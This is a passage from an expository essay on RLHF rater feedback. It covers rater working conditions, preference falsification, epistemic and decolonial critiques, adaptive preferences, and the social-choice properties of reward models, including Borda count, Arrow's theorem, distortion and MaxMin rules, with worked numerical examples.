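Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension, which makes the screening and the detailed rules reasonable. But he objects when a company trains a model this way and describes the result as the judgement of experts or the public. He compares this to laundering, because the company appears to share responsibility for harmful outputs that it still holds alone. He also points out that instructions often don't tell raters which role they have. A contractor who must check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her community's standards or her own.

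In the *Science* editorial *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms matter and which values AI systems should follow. A company can fairly reply that somebody has to write the instructions and that it will be blamed for the product. But Lazar and Nelson's objection would still apply if every contractor were well paid and agreed with every rule, because it concerns who has the right to decide, which experiments on raters cannot settle.

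### Working conditions

Experiments and interviews can show whether workers feel able to question instructions. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina that does data work for clients. They read 210 sets of instructions and held 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers. *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's word for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates.

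The instructions treated the clients' surroundings as normal. A "foreign language" was any language except English, so a Venezuelan who followed the rules would label her own language as foreign. Every example of a "mail truck" came from the United States Postal Service. The researchers also found warnings that workers could lose their pay or their access to a task.

Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence left workers with no choice but to obey. In Argentina, a client asked workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents to train a system that detects forgeries. Some workers were uneasy, and a manager described having to convince them that nobody would use the documents for a crime, while revealing little about the project because the company had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

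Most of these tasks involved images, forms or moderation, but in one that closely resembled chatbot feedback, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions. A worker who depends on such tasks has a strong reason to guess what the client wants. But Miceli and Posada did not compare labels from financially secure and insecure workers, so they cannot say how many answers economic pressure changed.

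Their sites may also show more pressure than is typical. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study of image labelling, included a company in Buenos Aires that employed about 200 people, mainly young residents of very poor neighbourhoods. Its researchers say they expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. Studying such a site can show how pressure works, but it is a poor way to estimate how common that pressure is. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) supports the general picture, describing power cuts, slow connections, outdated equipment and little legal protection in the region.

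*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a *Time* report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, and press coverage of a lawsuit accusing Scale AI of widespread wage theft. These reports are a reason to examine working conditions, but they don't show that low pay changed anyone's ratings.

The InstructGPT contractors gave a much happier account. Of the 19 who answered the survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, 18 agreed that they enjoyed the work, and none disagreed with either statement. They were a small team in regular contact with the researchers, so their conditions may have been better than those of workers paid by the piece. But they may also have been reluctant to complain to the people paying them.

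OpenAI has since also collected feedback from users. González Barman and colleagues note that by January 2024, people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers. These users do not depend on OpenAI for income, which removes one source of pressure. But they choose whether to respond, and the youngest, best educated and best connected people are probably more likely to.

### The opinions of early feedback-trained models

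In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested whether feedback had moved models towards the views of particular groups. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, and recorded how likely each model was to give each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

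Their measure is based on how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Suppose that 40% of people choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while a model always chooses the first. To match the people, 30% of the model's answers would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, which averages one step. The greatest possible distance is three steps, so the model scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

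Models trained only on internet text came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned more towards liberal, richer and better-educated people. AI21's feedback-trained model did not show this shift, so feedback does not always produce it. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model without feedback training, with text-davinci-003, a later one that had it.

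| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched the views of liberals and rich people better than those of conservatives and poor people. But it matched every group worse than the older model did, including liberals. One reason is that it typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%. For example, its answers almost always approved of Joe Biden, whereas Democrats disagree about him. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a later base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training.

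It is unclear whether the contractors passed on their own opinions. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the models matched best resemble the young, educated InstructGPT contractors, but they warn against concluding that they did, because OpenAI has not published the data or the identity of the raters behind its commercial models. Many of the contractors who answered the survey came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, yet the OpenAI models matched American Muslims comparatively poorly. This is only a hint that the contractors' opinions were not the source of the shift, since American Muslims may think quite differently from Bangladeshi freelancers. The instructions, the screening and the prompts are equally plausible sources.

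More recently, Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in 21 models, including some from early 2025, which mostly gave secular and self-expressive answers in English. Neither study changed the raters while keeping everything else the same. Ali and colleagues did, and found that the choice of rater group had a measurable effect, though a smaller one than some technical choices.

### What is safe to say

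A rater who knows which answer her employer wants may give it even if she disagrees. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls this preference falsification, stating a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. In his account, people consider the outcome they want, how others will react to their answer, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One person's answer rarely changes the outcome, so people often say what protects their reputation. Kuran uses this to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell quickly. Many people had supported them in public and opposed them in private, and each person who stopped pretending made it safer for others to stop.

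Suppose ten workers at a labelling company compare two chatbot replies about unpaid overtime, one defending it and one criticising it, and their manager can see their choices. Two workers approve of unpaid overtime and choose the reply that defends it. Six others disapprove but choose the same reply because they are afraid to say so. A developer who assumes the choices reflect the workers' views will conclude that 80% approve, when only 20% do.

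Asking more workers in the same situation doesn't help. The table gives the usual margin of error, the range that would contain 95% of samples of that size.

| Workers asked | Share expected to say they approve | Margin of error | Share who privately approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | ±25 points | 20% |
| 100 | 80% | ±8 points | 20% |
| 10,000 | 80% | ±0.8 points | 20% |

The margin of error measures only random sampling error. Fear biases every sample in the same direction, so a larger sample makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% share puts the defence of overtime 1.39 points above the criticism, whereas the workers' private opinions would put it 1.39 points below. Training on the recorded choices would therefore push the chatbot towards a reply that most of the workers reject.

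A rater who applies a company's rules while disagreeing with them is following instructions, not falsifying her preferences. She would falsify them only if the company asked for her own view and she misreported it. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their innate values. He adds that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model's behaviour matches the instructions.

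Checking whether raters are consistent would not catch falsification either, because a frightened rater who always gives the safe answer would look consistent and stay in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters' responses are not preferences, because people answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. In two feedback datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the results depend heavily on whose ratings are counted, but not that the removed raters were wrong.

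Survey researchers have a better tool, called randomised response. Each worker privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says she disapproves of unpaid overtime, whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. A manager who hears "I disapprove" cannot know whether the worker meant it. If 20% truly approve, about 10% of answers will be approvals, so researchers double that share to estimate the true figure. Because the coin adds randomness, they need 2.25 times as many people for the same precision. The method works only if workers believe that the coin protects them.

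Applying Kuran's idea to raters is still an argument by analogy, but some conditions for falsification clearly exist. The InstructGPT satisfaction survey was anonymous, but it was sent with questions about nationality, age and education. Each nationality listed at 5% represents a single person, so a contractor from Zimbabwe or Uruguay might reasonably have wondered how anonymous it was. This does not show that anyone lied about fair pay, since contented workers would have given the same answers. A direct test would be to tell a random half of a group of raters that their employer would see their choices, and the other half that only outside researchers would. If the two halves judged criticism of employers or AI companies differently, pressure would be the likely cause.

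### Whose judgement counts

Even people who speak freely may not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes two ways of wronging someone as a source of knowledge. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility. Her example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the concepts that a group needs to make sense of its experience. Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. Nobody yet used the term "sexual harassment", so when an official asked why she had left, she could only call her reasons personal, and she lost her claim for unemployment benefit.

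Screening raters by their agreement with reference answers can have much the same effect as testimonial injustice. Suppose an applicant judges 40 comments, and 12 contain insults that only people from her region would recognise. She flags all 12, but the reference answers don't. She therefore agrees with the reference on 28 of the 40 comments, or 70%, and fails a 75% threshold. Another applicant misses the regional insults and makes eight careless mistakes, so he scores 80% and passes. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice against the speaker, and a threshold that applies to everyone is not prejudice in that sense, but it can still remove the people who noticed the harm.

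Here too, the first applicant's suitability depends on which of Coyne's three roles raters are meant to fill. She is unsuitable if they are there to reproduce the developers' judgements, but if they are there to establish what is harmful, she is one of the best people available to ask. Coyne also suggests that excluding groups from judgements about harm may be a form of epistemic injustice.

The rating form can cause the second kind of problem. InstructGPT's contractors ticked a box if an answer denigrated a "protected class". According to González Barman and colleagues, these classes included race, religion, national origin or ancestry, sex, age, disability, veteran status and citizenship. The list closely resembles American anti-discrimination law and does not mention caste. A South Asian contractor who noticed an insult about caste would have to stretch "ancestry" to cover it or leave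 the box empty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research that found caste discrimination in language models, and say that most companies do not address it. This evidence does not show whether a better form would have prevented the discrimination.

Arzberger and colleagues make a broader argument based on feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and social position affect knowledge. They argue that people can share a value but differ about what counts as an instance of it, how to act on it and how much it matters compared with other values. In one of their invented examples, a rater under acute stress prefers a sympathetic reply to practical advice. The system then learns to offer sympathy to everyone, because the data do not include her stress. The researchers want developers to record raters' reasons and circumstances along with their choices.

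Arzberger and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and have not tested it. Recording raters' reasons is a sensible first step. Recording their circumstances is riskier, because an employer that knows a rater's religion, mood and income has more ways to put pressure on her. Raters could therefore answer less honestly unless someone other than the employer holds this information.

Standpoint theory makes the stronger claim that people in subordinate positions can sometimes see what others miss. González Barman and colleagues give an example from primatology. Researchers used to explain primate social hierarchies mainly by what the males did. They recognised the active role of females only when more women entered the field, whose own position in society made them sensitive to both sides of gender dominance. Similarly, a rater who has faced discrimination may recognise a veiled threat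 that other raters take for politeness.

Standpoint theorists such as Sandra Harding say that oppression can give people insight, but only if they think critically about their situation. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a rater has a standpoint just by recording their gender or ethnicity.

Some of this can be tested on AI feedback. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", far more Black raters than White raters saw a safety problem. That is evidence that the groups judged differently, but not that Black raters judged better. To test whether they did, researchers could let each group read the other's reasons and then rate again. If White raters often changed their minds and Black raters rarely did, that would suggest that the White raters had missed something. A few raters might change their answers to avoid looking prejudiced, so the second rating should be anonymous.

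Developers may need to exclude some raters' views. González Barman and colleagues think that sexist and racist values should not guide instructions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible boundary. Arzberger and colleagues cite critics who consider human rights intrinsically Western. This disagreement matters because whoever draws the boundary decides which raters' views count as another perspective and which count as wrong.

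### The decolonial critique

Kush Varshney argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) that current methods repeat a colonial pattern in which powerful outsiders treat their own morality as universal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise his charge as developers passing off their own "situated, unrepresentative, biased values" as universal and imposing them on the world. As a supporting example, they cite one of Anthropic's principles, which told a model to choose the response least likely to offend a "non-western audience" and so treated most of humanity as one audience.

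Varshney proposes that communities adapt open models to their own moral traditions. He draws on the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that belong to a particular person, time and place, as distinct from the duties everyone shares. This would reduce the power of a few companies, but it would not solve the problem of power inside a community. *Viśeṣa-dharma* itself has traditionally included caste duties. If senior men in a village choose the model's values, a young woman there may have no more say than if a company in California chose them.

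Some of Varshney's argument can be tested by measurement. Santurkar et al. and Zhang et al. both found that the models they tested fit some groups' opinions better than others'. Calling this colonial is a claim about history and justice, which measurements of opinion cannot establish.

### What people have learned to want

Protection from punishment and a fair hearing would not help if people had stopped wanting what they cannot have. An adaptive preference forms when someone adjusts to restricted options or unjust conditions. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to accept a limit, because the fox does not know what has happened to his judgement. He asks why a society should try to satisfy wants that a lack of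 options has shaped.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived in the region. Sen thought the women had grown used to expecting little. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), writes about Jayamma, who carried bricks in Kerala for years. The better-paid work of moulding bricks went to men, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were.

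The argument that such preferences are poor evidence of value has three steps.

1. A preference is evidence that an option is good for someone only if she would have been less likely to hold it had the option been bad.
2. An adaptive preference depends on which options are available, whatever their merits.
3. So an adaptive preference reveals little about which option is better for her.

To make the third step precise, suppose that 90% of the women for whom carrying bricks is the better job say they are content with it, and that 90% of the women who would do better as moulders say the same. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so a woman's answer is no evidence of which job is better for her. If only 30% of the second group said they were content, the ratio would be 3, and the answer would be useful evidence.

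Critics object that discounting people's preferences in this way is paternalistic. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. They resent some of the restrictions, value some of the benefits and weigh one against the other. An outsider who took their choice for mere conditioning would miss this. Powerful people's preferences adapt too. An engineer who enjoys working 70 hours a week may have adjusted to his office just as Jayamma adjusted to her circumstances, but nobody proposes to ignore his ratings.

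Defenders of the idea of adaptive preferences have several replies. Nussbaum judges people's situations by a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, and would guarantee these opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Sen also focuses on what people are able to do but prefers public discussion to a fixed list. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), gives the most careful reply to the charge of paternalism. She treats a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions hostile to flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She also insists that people with such preferences can still think for themselves, so outsiders should work out any change with them.

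Khader's account suggests that developers who suspect a preference is adaptive should improve the conditions in which raters choose, rather than delete or down-weight the raters' answers. A company that ignored poor women's ratings would replace their opinions with its own, which Varshney objects to.

A rater's choice can be hard to interpret because it can have several causes. For example, a user might write that her employer promotes only men, and a rater might prefer a reply that advises patience to one that advises a complaint.

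| Why the rater may have preferred patience | What might change her choice |
|---|---|
| She fears that her own manager will see it | Anonymity that she trusts |
| She has stopped expecting women to win promotion | Experience of workplaces where they do |
| She thinks a complaint would get the user dismissed | A version of the question in which the user has legal protection |
| She values harmony at work more than advancement | Perhaps none of these |

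Developers can fairly easily change the wording of the question and protect the rater's identity, but they cannot give her a different working life, so they will find it hardest to tell the second explanation from the fourth. Offering a wider set of replies may help, but reading about a fair workplace is a weak substitute for working in one. If she still prefers patience, that does not prove she values it.

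AI systems could also make adapted preferences last longer. Tomašev and colleagues simulate people whose personal assistants learn their values and influence them in return. At each step, a person's values move towards what suits her surroundings, and the assistant pulls them back towards its record of her past values. Leaving out chance and the influence of neighbours, the model is:

new value = old value + L × (value that suits her surroundings − old value) + S × (assistant's record − old value)

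Suppose a woman has adapted to a society that offers her little scope for ambition, which puts her at 0, and reforms then make 1 the value that suits her. L is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and S is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record of her values. With L = 0.1 and no assistant, she gets halfway to 1 in about seven steps. With S = 0.4 and an assistant whose record stays at 0, she never gets past 0.2. If the record moves 1% of the way towards her current values at each step, she eventually reaches 1, but she takes about 240 steps to get halfway.

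Tomašev and colleagues designed their model to study how values change in general, so applying it to adaptive preferences extends their work. The simulation's numbers depend on assumptions about how strongly an assistant influences its user, not on measurements of real people. No one needs to have bad intentions for the harm to occur, because the assistant holds the woman back by faithfully following her past preferences.

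## Combining the feedback of groups that disagree

Raters would disagree even if they faced no pressure and had always had good options. A developer who wants one system must combine the raters' conflicting choices into one set of scores. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, treats any method of doing this as a voting rule. Training a reward model on everybody's comparisons applies such a rule, even if the developers did not intend it.

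### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, or how often each answer wins against the rest. Training adjusts an answer's score until the total penalty stops falling. This happens when the wins that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for the answer match the wins it actually had:

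average over the other answers Z of 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(Z)))] = A's actual win rate

The left side rises with r(A), so an answer that wins more often ends up with a higher score.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that raters see every pair of answers equally often, and that the reward model can score each answer without affecting the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, drops the assumption about pairs. The model then ranks answers by how often they beat the answers raters were shown, so common answers count for more.

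A Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Suppose a chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement in legal or plain language. If most raters slightly prefer legal language and the rest cannot understand it, legal language still wins the Borda count.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Average welfare | 0.6 | 0.94 |

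If each rater always picks the answer she prefers, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher. Training therefore favours legal language, although plain language would be almost as good for the majority and would make the agreement readable for everyone else.

This result would change if raters wavered. If they followed the Bradley-Terry formula with these values as scores, the majority would pick A only 52% of the time and the minority would pick B 73% of the time, so B would win 58% of all comparisons. How often raters waver is some evidence of how much they care, but people can also be very consistent about minor things, such as a preferred spelling. Even if the minority always picks B, A wins if the majority picks it more than five times in six.

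Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but very harmful to those who need the grant.

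It doesn't follow that developers should always maximise average welfare. The values in the table are invented, and there is no agreed way to tell whether one person's 1 equals another's. Strong feelings can also be bad ones, and a minority furious at any mention of homosexuality could outweigh a mildly favourable majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

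### How the other answers affect the result

The Borda count agrees with a majority vote when there are only two answers, but may not when there are three or more. Suppose a man asks whether to take a job far from his ageing parents. Answer A advises him to go, B advises him to stay, and C also advises him to stay but is badly written. Of the raters, 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins the Borda count with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2, although most raters prefer A.

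| Answer | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

60% of raters choose A over B, but B gets the higher score once raters also compare both with C, because everybody prefers B to C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model wrongly predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A.

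Choosing B is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

The influence of duplicates is harder to defend. If the candidate set also contains three reworded copies of A, and raters have no overall preference among the four versions, each version of A totals 2.7 against 2.6 for B, so A is now ahead although no rater has changed their mind. This could easily happen in practice, because language models often write several versions of one answer, as GPT-4o did in Zhang and colleagues' study. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but developers still have to decide how similar answers must be for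 it to apply.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C, so it comes first. So developers who choose between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority's, as Ali and colleagues did in their toxicity experiment, are also choosing between voting rules.

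Raters can exploit these rules by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to think C better than B, A would total 1.2, C 1.0 and B 0.8, and A would win. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues give an example with ratings out of ten in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). One rater thinks an answer deserves 3, and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, she pulls the average from 5 down to 4, closer to her own view. If the developers used the median, it would be 6 whether she reported 3 or 0. A paid rater who never sees other people's answers has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

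Real reward models can also do worse than the Borda count. They score every answer with the same parameters, so improving the fit for one pair of answers can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple kind of reward model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

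A developer might hope to find a voting rule with none of these faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule except a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
3. If everybody ranks A above B, the result does too.
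4. The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people order A and B.

The Borda count breaks the last condition, which is why adding C to the comparisons put B ahead of A. Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters and three options to show how much the choice of rule can matter.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

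Three reasonable rules each pick a different winner. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the result with the smallest margin, A's win over B, so B comes first.

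Arrow's theorem does not rule out a fair way of combining feedback. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that avoiding dictators and vetoes requires relaxing the last condition, so that other options have some influence on how two answers are ranked. This may be acceptable, for example when it favours a compromise, but developers should then choose the candidate answers carefully. The first condition is also very demanding. If people differ only about how far to go in one direction, such as how long an answer should be, majority preferences do not form cycles.

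The theorem also covers only rankings. If developers knew how strongly each person felt, on a scale that meant the same thing for everyone, they could add up the strengths and meet the equivalent conditions without a dictator. But comparisons may not contain this information.

### How far the result can fall short

Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a small example that comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average value. Everybody values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B averages 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B averages −1. If people always pick the answer they prefer, B wins half the comparisons in both populations, so no method of training on those comparisons could distinguish the two populations.

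*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much this can reduce welfare. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any system could achieve to the average value the trained system achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half the value they could have had. The paper assumes that values run from 0 to 1 and that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with her own values multiplied by a consistency that is the same for everyone.

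If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about the following amount when there are many possible answers, where c is the consistency:

(c / 2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

Without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, RLHF can guarantee a distortion of at most the square of this figure.

| Consistency | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on every rule | Guarantee for RLHF |
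|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because they waver less and so reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. For example, if the consistency is 5, about 20% of people might value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Raters' choices between any two answers would then split evenly. The special answer has an average value of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08, but the data can't show which answer is special.

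These are worst cases in populations that Gölz and colleagues designed to be difficult, so they don't show how much welfare real systems lose. The same is true of their finding that RLHF can do far worse once the penalty applies. In their example, raters nearly always compare answers with one popular answer, C, and rarely compare A with B. The reward model fits the many comparisons with C at the expense of the few between A and B, and wrongly scores B higher than A. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, the penalty effectively limits the trained model to A and B, and it ends up favouring B. This failure requires raters to see answers very different from those the starting model writes. Developers often have raters compare the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case.

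They recommend an alternative called Nash learning, which uses the comparisons directly instead of turning them into scores. It trains a model whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the same distance of the starting point. No method has a better worst-case guarantee on distortion. Even so, Nash learning would choose legal language for the tenancy agreement if raters always picked what they preferred, because legal language wins head to head.

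Collecting more informative feedback may help more than improving the rule for combining it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, developers can work out what types of people a population contains from two comparisons per rater but not from one. They need to know which choices came from the same person, as they do in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets.

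### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, each answer has a mean score and a spread, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

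Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1 and 0, raters choose A 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt did not indicate which standard applied. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method therefore detected the mixed standards without any label for them.

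They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often reward models trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The distributional model is another version that assigns a probability to each of ten possible scores.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
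|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution of scores made the model more cautious and only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people with different values.

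Judging answers by the low end of people's ratings would give a great deal of influence to whoever objects most. On a question about contraception, a bland answer could beat one that most people find useful and a few find shocking. The spread of ratings also doesn't show who objects or whether they have good reason to. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, 2026) go further and recover several separate directions of preference from anonymous feedback, though only in simulated control tasks.

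### Priority for the worst-off, or equal weight for each group

Developers who know which group each rater belongs to can give the groups explicit weights. Gölz and colleagues cite Chakraborty and others' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) for the argument that ordinary training may follow the majority and ignore a minority. MaxMin-RLHF seeks the best result for whichever group is served worst.

For the tenancy agreement, this rule chooses plain language. The worst-served group gets 0.9 under plain language and 0 under legal language, and the majority gives up only 0.1. The rule can be much more expensive in other cases, such as this one with a smaller minority:

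| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average welfare | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The worst-served group gets 0.3 under A and 0.4 under B, so the rule chooses B. Each member of the minority gains 0.1 and each member of the majority loses 0.5. With 10 people in the minority and 90 in the majority, the total gain is 1 and the total loss is 45.

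Defenders of the rule can reply that losses add up over many questions. If the same 40% of people are outvoted on every prompt, they get a chatbot that never suits them, even though everyone's vote counted equally. This reply is strong only when the same people keep losing. The rule also depends on good measurement. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so the group that appears worst served may only be the one with the fewest raters.

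One less extreme rule, called Nash welfare, multiplies people's values instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare favours the equal answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. It can still favour an unequal answer if the gain is large enough.

Giving each group equal weight is simpler and limits how far a large group can dominate. If 900 raters come from one group and 100 from another, each rater in the smaller group counts nine times as much as one in the larger group. This makes the result less precise. A simple average across the 1,000 raters would be only as precise as one across 360 equally weighted raters.

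Developers sometimes also weight groups to correct an unrepresentative sample. If poorer students make up 20% of a company's raters but 50% of the students it serves, giving their answers more weight restores equality between individual students. By contrast, giving equal weight to groups that differ in size in the population gives each person in a small group more influence than each person in a large one.

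Giving each group equal weight also makes the result depend heavily on how the groups are defined. If a developer lists Protestants and Catholics separately but puts all Muslims in one category, Christians get two-thirds of the weight. Merging the two Christian categories would reduce that to half, even with the same raters and opinions.

### Where to spend the feedback budget

Developers can also help badly represented people by collecting more feedback from them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this for systems that adapt to each user. An AI model guesses which answer each person would prefer, and developers can afford to replace only some of these guesses with the person's real choice. The method estimates where a guess is likely to be wrong, then spends the budget where a correction adds most to this total:

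total = sum over people of weight × (accuracy + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

Accuracy measures how closely the training labels match a person's actual preferences. Developers can use the weight to favour a chosen group. When ρ is 1, an improvement counts equally whoever receives it. Lower values favour people whose preferences the data represent badly, and a sufficiently negative ρ gives priority to the worst-represented person. With ρ at −5, the same small improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone at 77% accuracy as for someone at 87%.

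Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on invented people with synthetic preferences, replacing 20% of the guesses with correct labels. The priority group was a random 10% of these people. The table gives accuracy scores for the African collection.

| How the budget was spent | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By the method, with equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
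| By the method, with double weight for the priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the weight while keeping ρ at 1 was harsher. It devoted more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people, which raised the priority group's accuracy by 9 to 10 points but reduced everyone else's. Lowering ρ softened this effect.

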